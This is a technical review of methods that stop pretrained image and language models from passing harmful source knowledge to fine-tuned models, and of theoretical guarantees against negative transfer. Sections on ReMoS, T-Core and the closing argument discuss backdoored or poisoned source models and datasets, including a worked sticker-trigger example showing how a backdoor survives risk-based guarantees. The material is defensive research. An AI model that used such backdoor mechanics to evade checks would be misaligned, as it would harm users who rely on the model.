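Here σ₋₁ is the smallest singular value, σ₋₂ the next smallest, and η the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a batch of three images has singular values 9, 4 and 1. Their squares add up to 98, so the weakest direction accounts for about 1% of the features' total squared size. With a weight of η = 0.001 and only the smallest value penalized (k = 1), the BSS penalty is 0.001. Halving the smallest value to 0.5 would cut the penalty by three quarters. With k = 2, the penalty is 0.017, and its gradient is four times as large for the middle value as for the smallest. An ordinary penalty on the size of all features would have its largest gradient on the 9, which BSS doesn't penalize. Decomposing a batch of b images with d features takes on the order of b²d operations, which is negligible for b = 48.

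Chen and colleagues gave three reasons for treating weak directions as harmful, all from experiments on indoor scenes. First, L2-SP did worse than ordinary weight decay, especially with few examples, which they took as a sign that it preserved irrelevant knowledge. Li and colleagues, however, had found L2-SP better on indoor scenes. Second, when they compared the weights before and after fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues found that nearly all directions stayed aligned in the early layers, but only the strong ones stayed aligned in the last layers. Third, the small singular values of the network's features shrank without any penalty when it had more target data. BSS is meant to produce the same shrinkage when data are scarce.

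The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BSS added to ordinary fine-tuning with weight decay. The source model was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Target dataset | 15% of target data | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Birds | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Cars | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Pets | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Aircraft | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

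BSS did not lower accuracy in any of these cases, and the gains were mostly larger with less data. They were small for dogs and pets, which ImageNet covers well. BSS also raised the average score of BERT, a language model, from 88.0 to 88.9 on four text tasks.

Chen and colleagues also tried removing the weakest one, two, four or eight feature directions from each batch of dog photographs, instead of shrinking them. Removing more directions helped when the dataset was small, which supports the idea that weak directions can do harm, but it could hurt when the dataset was large. This may be because a direction that is mostly noise with 15 examples per class can carry useful detail with 100.

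### Do small singular values show negative transfer?

Some of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2019) sharply questioned this explanation. One found the experiments solid but didn't see how the singular values related to negative transfer, and wrote that the first experiment shows only that L2-SP did worse than weight decay. Another reviewer asked why the authors hadn't simply reset the upper layers and retrained them, and why they compared BSS only with methods designed to prevent forgetting.

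The accuracy tables for BSS include no model trained without the source, so they can't show negative transfer. They show that BSS improves fine-tuning, but the improvement could come from ordinary regularisation. No one tested whether BSS removes a particular bias or backdoor. It would probably miss a backdoor, because it uses only features of target images, which normally don't contain the trigger.

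In later comparisons, BSS is less accurate on average than newer methods. *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (Yang, Huang and Wei, 2023) reports that accuracy across eight datasets averaged 86.56% with ordinary fine-tuning, 86.85% with BSS and 88.90% with the best previously published method. On one dataset, of skin lesion photographs, BSS lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

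Shen, Zhou and colleagues, in *Tuning Stable Rank Shrinkage*, report a much better result for BSS with 15% of the bird data, 53.5% against 45.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. But their figure for ordinary fine-tuning is identical to the one in the 2019 paper, while their BSS figure is 5.8 points higher than the 2019 one. A change in the training set-up therefore seems to have mattered more than BSS itself, which added 2.5 points in 2019. Plested and Gedeon (2022), in *Deep transfer learning for image classification*, argue that many reported failures of transfer have a similar cause, because people use settings designed for large, similar target datasets on small, dissimilar ones.

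Shen and colleagues report results for a vision transformer that don't reuse the 2019 numbers. With 15% of the data, BSS raised accuracy from 65.0% to 69.8% on birds, from 43.5% to 47.8% on cars and from 38.7% to 41.9% on aircraft. Of the four earlier methods they compared, BSS was the best on cars and aircraft but the worst on birds.

Their own method instead adds random noise to an input and penalises the change in the network's features, because they found that fine-tuned networks were about as sensitive to noise as their source models. Adding this penalty to BSS raised accuracy on cars from 44.0% to 47.2% with 15% of the data and a ResNet-50. With the penalty, each pass over the bird data took 187 seconds instead of 145.

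### Where learned knowledge sits in the weights

Work on forgetting gives some support to the idea that strong directions hold most of what a network has learned. In *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026) studied the singular values of weight matrices rather than those of features. The Marchenko–Pastur law, from random matrix theory, predicts the range of these values for random weights. Training pushes some of them outside this range, and Kallel and colleagues call the corresponding directions the "spectral edge".

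One study trained networks on four tasks in a row and then undid parts of the weight changes. Undoing the changes that involved the edge directions damaged the newest task more than undoing changes in an equal number of other directions. It also partly restored performance on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons. New learning and old knowledge therefore depend heavily on the same few directions.

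Fine-tuning a pre-trained GPT-2 on four new tasks raised its loss on general web text by 0.31. Blocking changes to the edge reduced this rise to 0.24, while blocking changes to an equal number of other directions made it larger.

Some singular values are unusually small for a random matrix, and protecting those directions as well preserved slightly more of GPT-2's pre-training. Kallel and colleagues also cite evidence that removing small components can do more damage after fine-tuning than before it. A weak direction in the weights may therefore hold something the network has learned. This doesn't directly contradict BSS, because a weak direction in the weights can still produce strong features if the inputs point that way. But it does cast doubt on treating small components as harmful. Large components can be harmful too, since a network can learn a bias as thoroughly as anything else.

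### Wrong labels in the pre-training data

The main study of how wrong pre-training labels affect adapted models also involves singular values. In *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning*, Hao Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced 5% to 30% of ImageNet's labels with random ones, trained source models on the altered dataset and adapted them to new tasks. They tested each adapted model on images like its training images and on images of a different kind, such as sketches for a model trained on photographs. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a vision transformer pre-trained on clean labels.

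| Wrong source labels | Familiar images, linear probing | Familiar images, full fine-tuning | Unfamiliar images, linear probing | Unfamiliar images, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.72 | +0.43 | −1.85 | −0.37 |
| 10% | +0.52 | +0.25 | −2.68 | −0.55 |
| 20% | −0.47 | −0.33 | −3.94 | −2.60 |
| 30% | −2.66 | −2.53 | −5.63 | −7.62 |

A few wrong labels slightly improved accuracy on familiar images, but any amount reduced it on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tests only on familiar images could therefore choose the worse source model. Full fine-tuning repaired much of the damage when up to 10% of the labels were wrong. At 30%, it left the transformer further behind on unfamiliar images than linear probing did. A ResNet-50 recovered better, with a loss of at most 0.56 points after full fine-tuning. Models trained on images with captions showed the same general pattern when Chen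 and colleagues swapped some of the captions.

They trace these effects to the singular values of the source features, which become more even as noise increases. In the three-value example, noise might change 9, 4 and 1 into 7, 5 and 2, reducing the largest value's share of the total from 64% to 50%. A slightly more even spread could help on familiar images because the features distinguish more things. With more noise, the extra directions mostly encode random labels, and the strongest direction transfers less well. The evidence is a correlation between the spread of the values and accuracy.

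Their remedy, NMTune, reshapes the features without retraining the source model. When the source is a black box, a small extra network turns its features F into new features Z. Training then minimises the usual loss plus three penalties:

L = L_CE + λ (L_MSE + L_COV + L_SVD)

L_CE is the classification loss and λ is 0.01. L_MSE preserves source knowledge by keeping Z close to F after both are scaled to the same size. L_COV discourages different features from encoding the same information. L_SVD is −σ₁/Σσⱼ, the negative of the largest singular value's share, so minimising it favours a stronger main direction. It is −0.64 for singular values 9, 4 and 1, and −0.50 for 7, 5 and 2. L_SVD has a similar aim to BSS, but L_COV tends to spread information over more directions, which BSS discourages.

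With NMTune, the source model trained on clean labels became the best one on familiar images, and the gap between clean and noisy source models shrank on unfamiliar images. Chen and colleagues also tested NMTune on five public image models whose training data probably contained wrong labels. It raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points over the same extra network without the penalties.

NMTune also helped source models trained on clean labels, so these gains don't show that it removed the effects of wrong ones. It relies on the overall shape of the features, so it can't find the particular concepts that a source model learned wrongly. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this when they confined the noise to certain ImageNet classes. Accuracy on tasks related to those classes began to fall at lower noise levels than accuracy on other tasks, and NMTune improved accuracy on both groups. But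 they measured average accuracy on each group, not the errors that the wrong labels had caused.

### Rare features and misleading cues

Yang and colleagues start from individual mistakes instead. They compared a network trained from scratch on bird photographs with a fine-tuned ImageNet model, and found that only the from-scratch network was right on 3.08% of the test images. Meftah and colleagues called this effect hidden negative transfer, and random seeds probably account for some of it here too.

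Yang and colleagues examined some of these images and found two kinds of faulty source feature. Rare features are ones that pre-training barely developed. A network can learn ImageNet's broad classes with little attention to the colour of a bird's neck, for example, so the fine-tuned model relied on better-developed features and missed the one it needed. Spuriously correlated features are ones that merely happened to occur together in pre-training. In one photograph, showing a bird feeder as well as the bird's head and tail changed the fine-tuned model's answer but not that of the network trained from scratch.

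Concept-Tuning looks for rare features by comparing the correct class, here a bird species, with the class that the model most easily confuses with it. Each feature has one weight in the last layer for each class. If the weights for the correct class are 2, 0.5 and 1, and those for the rival class are −1, 0.4 and 1, the differences are 3, 0.1 and 0, so the second and third features barely help to separate the two classes. The method takes the nine features with the smallest differences and crops the part of the image where each is most active. It then trains the network to give similar features to matching parts of birds of the same species and different features to parts of birds of other species.

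A second component deals with misleading cues. It treats the pre-training data as a hidden common cause that links features to labels. The usual way to remove such a link requires that data, so the method instead uses front-door adjustment, a technique from causal inference that needs only an intermediate step between features and answer. Parts of the image serve as this step. The method averages over these parts and over the features, and a penalty limits how much information passes through. The approximation doesn't completely remove the influence of pre-training.

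Concept-Tuning raised accuracy on the bird photographs from 78.0% to 85.0%, and with 15% of the data, from 45.3% to 60.7%. Average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 86.56% to 89.99%. Part of this gain comes from contrastive training on whole images, which several earlier methods also use. Adding the component for misleading cues to the one for rare features raised the eight-dataset average by only 0.08 points and lowered accuracy on skin lesions by 0.6 points. It helped more when data was limited, adding 2.6 points with 15% of the bird photographs.

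The evidence about the defects themselves is more limited. Heat maps show that Concept-Tuning attends to regions more like those used by a network trained from scratch, and it corrected one example that depended on the bird's neck. A stronger test would add and remove bird feeders in many photographs and count how often the model's answer changes.

### Removing weights that the target task doesn't use

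Zhang and colleagues designed ReMoS, short for "relevant model slicing", to directly target defects in a source model when developers don't know how it was trained or whether anyone attacked it. ReMoS runs the target examples through the source model and records which neurons they activate. It keeps the weights that matter for those examples, resets the rest and then fine-tunes the network. Because ReMoS chooses which weights to reset by their irrelevance to the target task, the developer doesn't have to know what the defect is.

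In the earlier linear example, fine-tuning never corrected the third weight. A slicing method would reset that weight because no target example uses it, which would remove the defect. Defects are harder to remove from deep networks, where they may share neurons with useful knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and seven kinds of defect across four models and eight datasets. ReMoS reduced inherited defects by 63% to 86% in image tasks and by 40% to 61% in language tasks, and lowered accuracy by an average of 3%. If 80% of the inputs that mislead a source image model also misled the fine-tuned one, a 75% reduction would lower that share to 20%, a large improvement that would still leave the model open to some attacks.

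*Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) found that removing more weights works better. Its method, SeaM, also removes weights that are irrelevant to the target data. In a comparison on ResNet-18 that followed Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the defect inheritance rate was 44% with ordinary fine-tuning, 20% with ReMoS and 12% with SeaM. ReMoS removed only 10% of the weights in ResNet-18 and 3% in ResNet-50. Both methods were slightly less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, but SeaM lost less accuracy than ReMoS.

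These rates cover inputs that already mislead the source model. An adapted model could resist them and still fail on inputs that an attacker designs for it. Slicing also offers little protection against a bias that the target data share. If grass appears in every target photograph of a cow, the neurons that detect grass look relevant, and slicing keeps them.

### When the target data may be poisoned too

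Slicing uses the target data to identify which neurons are needed. If an attacker has added images with a trigger to that data, the neurons that respond to the trigger may also seem relevant. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) addresses backdoors in the pre-trained encoder (the part of the model that produces features), the target dataset or both.

The paper's method, Trusted Core Bootstrapping (T-Core), picks out data and neurons that there is good reason to trust and builds the new model from them, whereas most defences try to detect what is malicious. The defender therefore doesn't need a description of every possible trigger, which helps when attacks vary. But a poisoned example that gets into the trusted core can influence everything built on it, and wrongly rejecting a clean example removes it from training and may reduce accuracy.

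The evaluation tests for the defect itself, using five ways of poisoning an encoder and seven ways of poisoning a dataset, across five datasets. T-Core did better overall than the 14 other defences tested. This gives broader evidence than an accuracy score could, though an attacker who knows the method could try to make poisoned data look trustworthy.

### Fragile source models and epsilon-scheduling

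Removing parts of a network is a less promising way to reduce fragility, because the features that attackers exploit are often useful on ordinary images. The alternative is to train the network on attacked inputs from the target task. At each training step, an algorithm looks for the change to each input that raises the loss most, within a limit called epsilon (ε), and the network trains on the altered inputs.

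*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) found that robust fine-tuning from a fragile source model can adapt slowly to the target task ("delayed task adaptation") and end with worse performance than the model could have reached ("suboptimal transfer"). The paper's explanation is that, near the source weights, the loss on attacked inputs behaves very differently from the loss on ordinary ones.

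Epsilon-scheduling changes the size of the allowed attack during training, so that the network can begin to learn the task before the attack reaches full size. For example, a schedule could start near zero and rise to 0.03. The fragile linear model with 3,072 inputs shows why this could help. Changing every input by 0.03 could reverse all its answers, but changes of 0.003 would probably leave most of them unchanged, so the model could learn more about the task from the errors that remain.

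This method pushes the network to change whatever fails under attack, without identifying or removing any particular piece of source knowledge. It therefore covers only the kinds of attack used in training. Unlike BSS or NMTune, it aims for robustness to attack as well as ordinary accuracy, but this kind of training often loses some accuracy to gain robustness. It also takes more computation because every training step includes a search for damaging inputs. The paper leaves open whether delayed adaptation is the only cause of the poor results, and which properties of a source model matter for robustness after fine-tuning if the source doesn't have to be robust itself.

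## Can a learner discount the source so that it never does worse than without it?

A filter needs some sign of which source knowledge is harmful, but other methods do not. They leave the source model unchanged, train an additional component on the target data, and use the same data to set how much to rely on the source. For several of these methods, there are proven bounds on how much a bad source can raise the average target error.

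### A second network beside the frozen source

*Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* proposes a method called REFINE. It freezes the source model and takes its features f(x), a list of p numbers. It then trains a second, usually smaller network h on the raw target inputs, together with a last layer that combines the two:

g(x) = v·f(x) + u h(x)

Only h, u and v change in training. If the source features are useless, v can shrink to zero and h can learn the task on its own, as in training from scratch. If the features are good, h only has to learn what they miss.

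It matters that h sees the raw input because extra layers on top of frozen features can't recover information that the source model has discarded. In one test on product reviews, making these layers up to 500 times larger left accuracy at about 65% to 66%. A network trained from scratch reached 68.5%, and REFINE reached 70.3%.

The theory covers regression with squared loss. It assumes that the target function takes values between −1 and 1, that the labels add random noise, and that training finds the exact minimum. Let β be the smoothness of the functions involved (roughly, how many derivatives they have) and d the number of input dimensions. Let ρ* be the size of the residual, the part of the target function that the best linear combination of source features misses. This size is a Hölder norm, which counts how steep and jagged a function is as well as how large. If h has the right size,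 the expected excess risk is at most of the order

ρ*^(2d/(2β+d)) n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + p/n

up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of target examples.

The second term is the parametric error from estimating the p weights in v, and doubling the data halves it. The first term is nonparametric because h must fit a function of unknown shape. It falls more slowly as the data grows, but a good source reduces it by shrinking the residual.

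With three input dimensions and β = 1.5, the bound becomes ρ*/√n + p/n, ignoring constants. For n = 10,000 target examples and p = 10 source features, the bound is 0.011 if ρ* = 1. It falls to 0.002 if the source features explain most of the target function and ρ* = 0.1.

The right size for h depends on ρ*, which a developer doesn't know. The full theorem therefore lets the developer use a guess, ρ, and in this example the first term becomes

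(ρ log n + ρ*²/ρ) / √n

If the developer guesses 0.1 and the truth is 1, the part with ρ* is ten times as large as with the right guess. If the developer guesses 1 and the truth is 0.1, the bound loses most of the advantage of a good source. Choosing the weight k when estimating a single number poses the same difficulty. Here, though, a bad guess increases the bound by only a constant factor, and the error still falls with n at the usual from-scratch rate.

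### What the no-negative-transfer corollary promises

The corollary compares worst-case expected excess risk over a class of target functions. For a fixed set of smooth source features, the class contains every function within a distance γ < 1, in the same norm, of some linear combination of the features whose weight vector has length at most 1. Up to logarithmic factors, REFINE's worst-case risk over this class is of the same order as the smaller of the worst-case risks for linear probing and for a network of comparable size trained from scratch.

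A particular target task may be much easier than the worst one in its class, so a network trained from scratch could do better than REFINE without contradicting the corollary. The corollary also assumes that the number of source features stays fixed as the target data grow. In the paper's image tests, the source network had 2,560 features and there were 4,000 target examples, so p/n is 0.64. The logarithmic factor multiplies this by about eight, giving about 5. Always predicting zero has an excess risk of at most 1, so the bound is uninformative at this scale. In the three-dimensional example, p/n would not fall below 1/√n until there were about 6.6 million target examples.

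A separate proposition covers a single fixed target function and doesn't require a guess at ρ*. In that case, REFINE's excess risk is at most about the smaller of the two baselines' excess risks, plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. If a baseline's excess risk also approaches zero, the extra term could be larger than that risk, and the proposition doesn't show which method has the lower excess risk.

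### What the tests found

Most of the image tests used CIFAR-10 as the target, with 4,000 labelled images and a small convolutional network. The source was a larger network that the researchers had trained on 10,000 images, often after corrupting the labels or unbalancing the classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Source training data | From scratch | Linear probing | LoRA | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
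| CIFAR-10, 40% of labels flipped | 56.1 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% of labels flipped | 56.6 | 19.5 | 22.9 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-10, related classes confused and noise added | 56.5 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven classes | 56.4 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.6 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 54.4 |

(The paper once describes its baseline as reusing pre-trained features, but elsewhere treats it as training from scratch. The scores fit the second description, since they barely change with the source.)

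The second row is the best evidence for REFINE. With 80% of the source labels flipped, linear probing and LoRA lost more than 30 points, while REFINE did as well as a network that had never used the source. With 40% flipped, the source was still useful, and REFINE kept the benefit. Linear probing came within a point of REFINE there, so most of the gain came from the source features rather than the second network.

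In the last row, REFINE caused negative transfer, scoring 2.2 points below training from scratch. Repeated runs of each method varied by only about 0.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The theorem permits this result because it allows REFINE's error to exceed that of training from scratch by a constant factor. REFINE was wrong on 45.6% of images and training from scratch on 43.4%, a ratio of 1.05. The theorem also concerns squared error at an exact minimum, whereas the tests measured the accuracy of classifiers after 30 passes of gradient descent.

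In the appendix's tests on tabular data with 80% of the source labels flipped, REFINE was also less accurate than the model without the source in six of eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Most of these gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, so they show rough parity and little harm, not the consistent improvements that the paper's text describes.

REFINE can also use several sources at once. The researchers trained eight source networks on 2,000 images each, with half the labels corrupted. REFINE reached 52.5% with all eight, compared with 49.3% for training from scratch and 48.2% for a classifier that used only the combined source features.

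None of these comparisons includes full-network fine-tuning, which can also repair bad source features. The models were also small. The target network for CIFAR-10 had three convolutional layers and reached 56% accuracy when trained from scratch, far below the 95.4% that a ResNet-18 reached on the full dataset in Zhang, Sang and colleagues' experiments. The sources for the text tests were trained on only 2,000 reviews. REFINE's trainable part was about 5% of the size of the source model in most image tests but 97% in the text tests, so it isn't always a small addition.

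The one large pre-trained model was scGPT, which was trained on the gene activity of single cells. The task was to identify the anatomical region of each cell in a human lymph node. The target data also included the cells' positions, which were not in scGPT's training data. Performance was measured by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. With 1,000 labelled cells, methods that used only scGPT's features scored 0.24 to 0.29, a network trained from scratch with the positions scored about 0.47, and REFINE scored about 0.52. With 3,000 labelled cells, REFINE scored above 0.70.

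The methods that used scGPT's features alone scored low, but this is weak evidence of negative transfer because they lacked the positions. Comparing REFINE with the network trained from scratch is fairer, since both had the positions. The source raised the score by about 0.05 in that comparison.

### Using the source only near the boundary

REFINE gives the source one set of weights for all inputs. Fan, Gao and Klusowski (2023), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data*, decide separately for each input whether to use the source. Their method, Transfer Around Boundary (TAB), is for tasks with two possible answers. A model trained on the target data estimates the probability that the answer is "yes". TAB uses the target model's answer if this estimate is at least τ away from ½, and the source classifier's answer otherwise.

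This limits the damage because mistakes near the boundary add little error. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.55, answering "no" is wrong 55% of the time and answering "yes" is wrong 45% of the time, so the worse choice adds 10 percentage points of error, compared with 80 when the probability is 0.9.

Suppose that τ = 0.1 and that every target estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. The source then determines the prediction only where the true probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and predicting the less likely label there adds at most 40 percentage points to the error rate. If 10% of inputs fall in this range, even a source that always favors the less likely label adds at most 4 points overall.

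How much the source helps depends on what Fan and colleagues call the ambiguity level. They first define the source's signal strength at an input. This is the distance of the source's probability from ½ if it is on the same side as the target's probability, and zero if it is on the other side. The ambiguity level is then an upper limit, ε(z), on

E[ |η(x) − ½| , counting only inputs where |η(x) − ½| ≤ z and the source signal is weak ]

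where η(x) is the true target probability. "Weak" means that the signal strength is at most C|η(x) − ½|^γ, for constants C and γ that describe how informative the source is elsewhere.

For example, suppose 5% of inputs have a target probability of 0.6 and a source probability of 0.3. The source probability is on the wrong side of 0.5, so its signal strength is zero, and these inputs contribute 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the ambiguity level. Following the source on them would add twice that, or 1 percentage point, to the error rate.

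The main theorem bounds TAB's excess risk by the smaller of two quantities, up to constants and a small term for unlucky samples. The first is the source classifier's risk where its signal is strong, plus ε(2τ). The second is τ^(1+α), where a larger α means fewer inputs lie close to the boundary. If τ matches the accuracy of the target estimates, the second quantity is the usual rate for learning from target data alone, up to logarithmic factors. Source errors far from the target boundary don't affect the bound, because the target model classifies those inputs.

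For logistic regression with d normally distributed inputs, of which at most s matter in the target task, the bound is roughly the smaller of

s log d / n_P + Δ² and s log d / n_Q

where n_P and n_Q are the numbers of source and target examples and Δ is the angle between the two sets of true weights. Take d = 1,000, s = 10, 1,000 target examples and 100,000 source examples. The target data alone give about 0.069. With an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6°), the source gives about 0.011. Beyond about 15°, the source no longer improves the bound. No method can do better than this in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

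Fan and colleagues suggest setting τ between 0.5/√n_Q and 1/√n_Q, which is 0.025 to 0.05 with 400 target examples. A developer can also choose τ by comparing error rates on target data. The rule needs only the source's answers, so in practice it could work with a downloaded classifier.

### Keeping the source's direction but not its scale

A linear source model can be right about which inputs matter and in what proportion, but wrong about the overall size of the effect. This happens, for example, when the source study measured a related outcome or standardised its data in an unknown way. Gu, Han and Duan (2022), in *Robust Angle-Based Transfer Learning in High Dimensions*, propose a method for this case, angleTL, which needs only the source weights w⁰. It chooses the target weights w that minimise

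(1/n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖² − 2η w⁰·w

The last term rewards weights that point the same way as the source's. Up to a constant, the two penalty terms equal λ‖w − (η/λ)w⁰‖², so angleTL is biased regularisation towards a rescaled source. The source keeps its original scale when η = λ, and the method reduces to ordinary ridge regression, without the source, when η = 0.

In Hedges's analysis, the best multiple of the source weights depended on how well the two tasks matched. AngleTL chooses that multiple, η/λ, by cross-validation. If the true source weights are (3, 1) and the true target weights are (6, 2), biased regularisation at the original scale pulls the target weights towards values half the right size, while angleTL can set η/λ to 2.

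AngleTL includes ridge regression without the source as one of its options, so with the best settings it can't do worse than that. But cross-validation on a small target dataset won't always find those settings. Gu and colleagues expect angleTL to do no worse than the methods it contains only "under suitable conditions". In their theory, the penalty gives the source more weight when the target signal is weak, which is also when target data alone are least informative.

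### Planning for the worst combination of sources

SAFEW, a method from Guo and Li (2018), in *A General Formulation for Safely Exploiting Weakly Supervised Data*, combines the predictions of several models, which could come from different sources. It also needs a baseline trained on the target data alone. For a batch of unlabelled inputs, let yᵢ be the list of model i's predictions and y⁰ the baseline's. SAFEW chooses its own predictions y by solving

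max over y, min over α: ℓ(y⁰, Σ αᵢyᵢ) − ℓ(y, Σ αᵢyᵢ)

The weights α are nonnegative and sum to 1, and ℓ is the loss. The method assumes that the truth is some weighted average of the models and picks the predictions with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline across these averages.

For squared loss, SAFEW's solution is the weighted average of the models' predictions that is closest to the baseline's predictions. Suppose that, for two patients, model A predicts 0 and 0, model B predicts 4 and 0, and the baseline predicts 3 and 2. Every weighted average of A and B predicts 0 for the second patient, and the closest one to the baseline is (3, 0). If the true values are 1 and 0, the baseline's squared errors total 8 and SAFEW's total 4.

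Guo and Li prove that SAFEW is never worse than the baseline if the truth is one of the allowed weighted averages. Otherwise, it can do worse. In the example, if both true values are 3, the baseline's squared errors add up to 1 and SAFEW's to 9. Another theorem limits the loss in such cases, but the limit depends on how far the truth is from the best weighted average, which a developer can't measure without labels.

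With squared loss and no restriction on the weights, adding the baseline to the list of models would make SAFEW perfectly safe, but it would gain nothing from the sources. The closest weighted average to the baseline would be the baseline itself.

### Was REFINE the first?

The REFINE paper says it is, to its authors' knowledge, "the first theoretical work that ensures protection against negative transfer". This is wrong as a general claim, because Du and colleagues' guarantee for choosing among candidates by validation dates from 2016. The table lists later guarantees.

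| Method | First version | What it uses from the source | Main limit on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFEW (Guo and Li) | 2018 | Predictions of several models | The truth must be a weighted average of them |
| Validation with a tolerance (Hanneke and Kpotufe) | 2019 | A trained classifier | Constant factors |
| AngleTL (Gu and colleagues) | 2022 | Linear weights | The best settings must be known |
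| TAB (Fan and colleagues) | 2023 | A trained classifier | Two classes, logarithmic factors |
| REFINE | 2025 | Frozen features | Smooth targets, worst case, logarithmic factors |

The 2019 result is perhaps the closest precedent. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh, 2023) describes it as showing that a learner can match the better of the error rates from the source data and the target data without knowing which is better. This already rules out negative transfer, up to a constant factor.

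Gu and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in October 2022, and Fan and colleagues posted *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data* a year later. Both papers appeared in leading statistics journals in 2025, the first in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* and the second in the *Annals of Statistics*. The REFINE paper cites neither of them, nor the 2019 result. It does discuss SAFEW, which it describes as theoretically sound but too demanding in its assumption and its computation. The objection to the assumption is fair, but the one about computation is less convincing because Guo and Li reduce the problem to a standard quadratic or linear program.

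A narrower claim may still hold. REFINE's theorem covers frozen features from any source network combined with a second neural network that learns the residual, and none of the earlier results in the table covers that combination.

### What a learner can't find out from the data

All these methods have to judge the source with limited target data. In *Help Me Help You*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2026) use small examples to show how common ways of doing this fail. Pooling the source and target data fails if the source labels are all wrong and outnumber the target labels. Fine-tuning, which they model as choosing the best target predictor among those that do well on the source, fails if all of those predictors do badly on the target.

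Validation protects against a bad source but can also lead a developer to reject a good one. Suppose that all target inputs look the same and that the answer is "yes" for 55% of them. The source model always answers "yes", which is the best any model can do here. A developer has 25 labels for training and 25 for validation. There is a 31% chance that most training labels are "no", in which case the target-only model always answers "no". There is also a 31% chance that most validation labels are "no". Both happen about 9% of the time, and the developer then rejects the source model for a worse one.

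The 2019 rule remedies this by keeping the source model unless its validation error exceeds the target-only model's by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 20 percentage points, the chance of wrongly rejecting the source in this example drops to about 1%.

But with the same tolerance, the rule also accepts a source that really is somewhat worse. In the theory, the tolerance shrinks as data accumulate, and if it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, it would be 1 point with 10,000 validation examples. A developer who uses this rule therefore can't be sure that the source does no harm, only that any harm is too small for the target data to detect reliably.

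Hanneke and Kpotufe also show that, in the worst case, no method of combining the two datasets improves on the better one alone by more than a constant factor. This holds when all one knows is how badly a predictor that does well on the source can do on the target. Their more refined measure of how the tasks are related gives no better rate for linear regression, or for any convex loss over a convex set of predictors.

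Estimating a single number shows how large that constant is. With the best weight on the source, the expected error is 1/(n/v + 1/d²), which is at least half the smaller of the two separate errors, v/n and d². The good guess in that example came close to this limit.

Larger gains are possible when each dataset provides information the other lacks. Suppose two classifiers do equally well on the source photographs of cows, one by recognising the animal's shape and the other by recognising grass. A few target photographs of cows on sand can rule out the grass classifier, and the learner can then use the plentiful source data to fit the shape classifier more precisely.

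Hanneke and Kpotufe's algorithm finds all predictors that are nearly the best on the target data and all that are nearly the best on the source data. If the two sets overlap, it returns a predictor from the overlap. Otherwise, it picks the predictor with the lowest source error from a stricter set of good target predictors. It achieves the faster rate where one exists and is never worse in order than learning from the target data alone. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe such procedures as mostly theoretical, although the one for linear regression only requires solving a convex problem, which a computer can do efficiently.

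If a developer has only a trained model and the source's owner happened to release the grass classifier, the developer can reject it but can't go back to the source data to learn the shape classifier.

Choosing the type of model at the same time makes things harder. Hanneke and colleagues consider a series of model classes of increasing size, such as ever wider networks. How useful the source data are depends on the class. In their theory, n_P source examples give an excess risk of about

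(D/n_P)^(1/(2ρ)) + the target excess risk of the best source predictor

where D is the complexity of the class and ρ, the transfer exponent, measures how weakly success on the source implies success on the target. Let D be 100 and the last term zero. A million source examples are then worth a million target examples if ρ = 1, but only 10,000 if ρ = 2 and 1,000 if ρ = 4.

Someone who knew ρ and the last term for every class could choose the class that transfers best. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can match this choice from the data alone, and that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. But even without knowing how the tasks are related, a learner can match the better of two options, which are using the smallest class that contains the best source predictor and learning from the target data alone.

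### Why a safe average can hide an unsafe model

A backdoor whose trigger never occurs naturally adds nothing to the target risk, so a guarantee that limits only this risk can't rule it out. If the trigger appears in 1% of inputs, the backdoor can raise the error rate by at most 1 percentage point, so a guarantee with 2 points of slack doesn't rule it out either. None of these papers makes this argument, but it follows from the definition of risk.

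In REFINE, the source features feed directly into the answer. Suppose a positive score means "native species", one source feature has a weight of −0.5, and a yellow sticker raises this feature from 0 to 0.8. The sticker then lowers the score by 0.4, which turns a score of 0.3 into −0.1. The second network could cancel this effect, but training doesn't push it to do so if no target photograph has a sticker. Training also tends to put more weight on a source's features if the source does well on ordinary inputs. REFINE's bound is therefore lowest for an accurate source, which is what an attacker who plants a backdoor would try to supply.

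AngleTL keeps a fraction η/λ of the source weight in any direction along which the target inputs never vary, because the data contribute nothing there, by the span argument. With the source weights (1, 0, 2) from the earlier example and η/λ = 0.8, the unused third weight ends at 1.6. Cross-validation chooses η/λ based only on how well the rest of the source fits the target data.

SAFEW's regression predictions are weighted averages of the predictions of the models it combines. If every source model gives the same wrong answer to an input, SAFEW predicts that answer too, whatever the baseline predicts. Such a case violates the theorem's assumption, but a learner can't detect this from unlabelled data.

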